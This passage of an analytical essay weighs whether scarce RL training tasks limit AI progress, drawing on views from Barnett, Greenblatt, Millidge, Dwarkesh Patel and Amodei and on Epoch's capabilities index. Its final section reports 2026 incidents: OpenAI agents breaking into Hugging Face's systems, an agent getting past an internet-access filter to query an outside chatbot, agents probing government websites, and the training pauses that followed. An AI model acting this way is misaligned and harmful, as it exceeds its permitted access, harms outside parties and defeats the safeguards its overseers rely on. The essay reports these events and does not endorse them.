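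People could not write that much material in a reasonable time. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, and Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would need almost nine years even if writing a task took no longer than doing it. Handshake's bankers spent eleven times as long writing each task as it takes to complete, and at that ratio Mercor's experts would need about a century.

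Barnett and colleagues propose to get around this with "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification. The grader runs both the copy and the original and checks that they behave identically. Simple command-line tools would come first, then websites, professional software and games. The internet holds a lot of software, so this could provide long tasks with exact grading. Measured in working time, copying a program that takes 160 hours to write would provide as much practice as 1,920 five-minute problems.

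They admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that the method would lead to full automation of work, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management. So the method would do little for the office tasks that are hardest to supply.

Greenblatt disagrees that better RL environments will cause a jump in progress. In September 2025 he responded to people who thought developers had so far used very poor environments and that models would improve much faster with good ones. He expected environments to keep improving and to matter a lot, but thought earlier improvements had already contributed to the existing trend. In his view, progress looks steady from outside because it combines many advances, each of which seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and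 it would slow down without new ones.

One objection is that developers only recently started to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. Greenblatt replies that the people and money for environments would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. He accepts that environments could be a much better investment than anything else, but sees little public evidence that they are. He calculates that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000, but someone has to organise the people who make them.

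Greenblatt contradicts Barber and Denain less than it seems. If developers need a growing supply of better tasks to stay on trend, tasks can be a bottleneck even though buying more of them produces no burst of progress. Their real disagreement is about how much developers would gain if that supply grew faster, and Greenblatt guesses that environments are not the most important factor.

### Bespoke training as a sign of weakness

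Other writers conclude from the same spending that current models learn badly. Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger set of training data that is much closer to what developers test. He compares the paid experts to those who helped programmers turn their knowledge into rules in an earlier era of AI. He thinks that if models need so much custom-made material, they lack something central to general intelligence, and human-level AI is probably somewhat further off.

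Millidge suggested testing his claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same improvement as using 12 times as much computing, and better designs gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times as much.

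This supports Millidge's account of the past, though the models were tiny by frontier standards and the tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. Most of the newer data came from filtering the same web pages more carefully. The experiment didn't include expert-written material or RL, so it can't show how much another thousand accounting tasks would improve a model.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who writes with Kourabi) builds on Millidge's point. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job as people do, which would make it pointless to teach them Excel in advance, or they won't, in which case human-level AI is not close. He sees developers' purchases as a sign that they don't expect models to learn this way soon.

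Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her next small task would need its own training. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of their work.

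In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the question to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill. He compared them to the text used in pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects RL to follow the same path as it moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He conceded that models need far more examples than people do, but guessed that this would not matter.

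Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies more bluntly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that developers build environments because the method clearly works, while learning on the job does not yet. A developer might therefore buy environments even if it expected a better method within a few years. Dwarkesh Patel had also considered the argument that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

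Both men have commercial ties to the subject. Amodei's company sells the models, and Labelbox, an environment vendor, sponsored the interview. Experiments on transfer partly support both men, since practice on some websites helps with unfamiliar ones, but RL on mathematics often fails to help with quite different work. If Amodei is right, each new occupation will need fewer tasks than the last, and the supply of tasks will limit progress less. Developers will need new tasks for every job, and perhaps every employer, if Dwarkesh Patel is right. They could still automate a lot of work, but the supply of tasks would remain important for as long as they rely on this method.

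### Progress since August 2025

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score to compare models over several years. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later update estimated 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models therefore improved at about the same rate as before, or very slightly faster.

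Greenblatt's forecast fits this evidence best. Mercor's billings multiplied, investors funded dozens of environment companies, and the index stayed close to its trend. No sudden jump occurred like the one the comparison with GPT-3 might suggest, but Barnett and colleagues gave no date for it, and no developer is known to have trained on 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

The index also shows no slowdown, which counts against the idea that a growing shortage of tasks was already holding models back. But it doesn't show that tasks were plentiful. Developers may have stayed on trend only by buying many more of them, and the index might have risen by 20 points a year if good tasks had been easy to find.

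The index is a weaker test of the claim about generalisation, because developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks. Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam. Sales are a useful second measure, since customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Hindustan Times reports that much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. The models have evidently become more useful as well as better at tests. But software is also the field with the most training tasks, so the sales growth doesn't show that models can become useful without bespoke training.

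### Models that build environments

If models could make good tasks for themselves, developers could increase the supply of tasks as fast as they added computing power. Models already do much of the programming. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. Still, writing the software for an environment is unlikely to remain the main difficulty.

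The gain from automating part of the work depends on that part's share of the cost. In the example of 3,000 tasks that share a $300,000 copy of an office program, the software accounts for about a sixth of the cost. If models built it for nothing, the same budget would buy 20% more tasks. If they also did half of the experts' work, it would buy 2.4 times the original number. The supply would grow quickly only if models took over much of the writing and checking, which they do much better in software than in other fields.

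Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the benefit of using models to build environments would probably arrive gradually, because models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new kind of high-quality environment. By that estimate, a model working alone would need at least an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. He accepted that progress could accelerate if models generate their own training material, much as it could with automated AI research.

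Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as something similar, "closing the loop", in which its models improve their successors. Such models, instead of researchers, could run experiments to find out which training tasks help, but each experiment uses computing power that Anthropic could sell. Models that build environments may therefore make computing power the scarcer input again, at least in fields where software can check the results.

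### Pauses in training

In 2026, developers also held back RL when they had both tasks and chips. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the RL that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

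On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work, so the pause had not stopped OpenAI from bringing out new models.

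More accountants, cheaper tasks or faster delivery would not have shortened any of these pauses, because the developers needed better isolation and monitoring to keep their agents from acting outside the training environment. RL chips at OpenAI stood unused in August because of such a pause, not a shortage of tasks.

The pauses were too short to have much effect on the index. At 16 points a year, a two-week pause would have lowered it by about 0.6 points, even if all other work had stopped too. Longer pauses could matter more, but Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that it won't slow down unless its competitors do too. Safety work may also affect the supply of tasks directly. If developers require every environment to pass a security review before they train a model in it, each environment will cost more and arrive later, and the people who can do these reviews are also in short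 supply.
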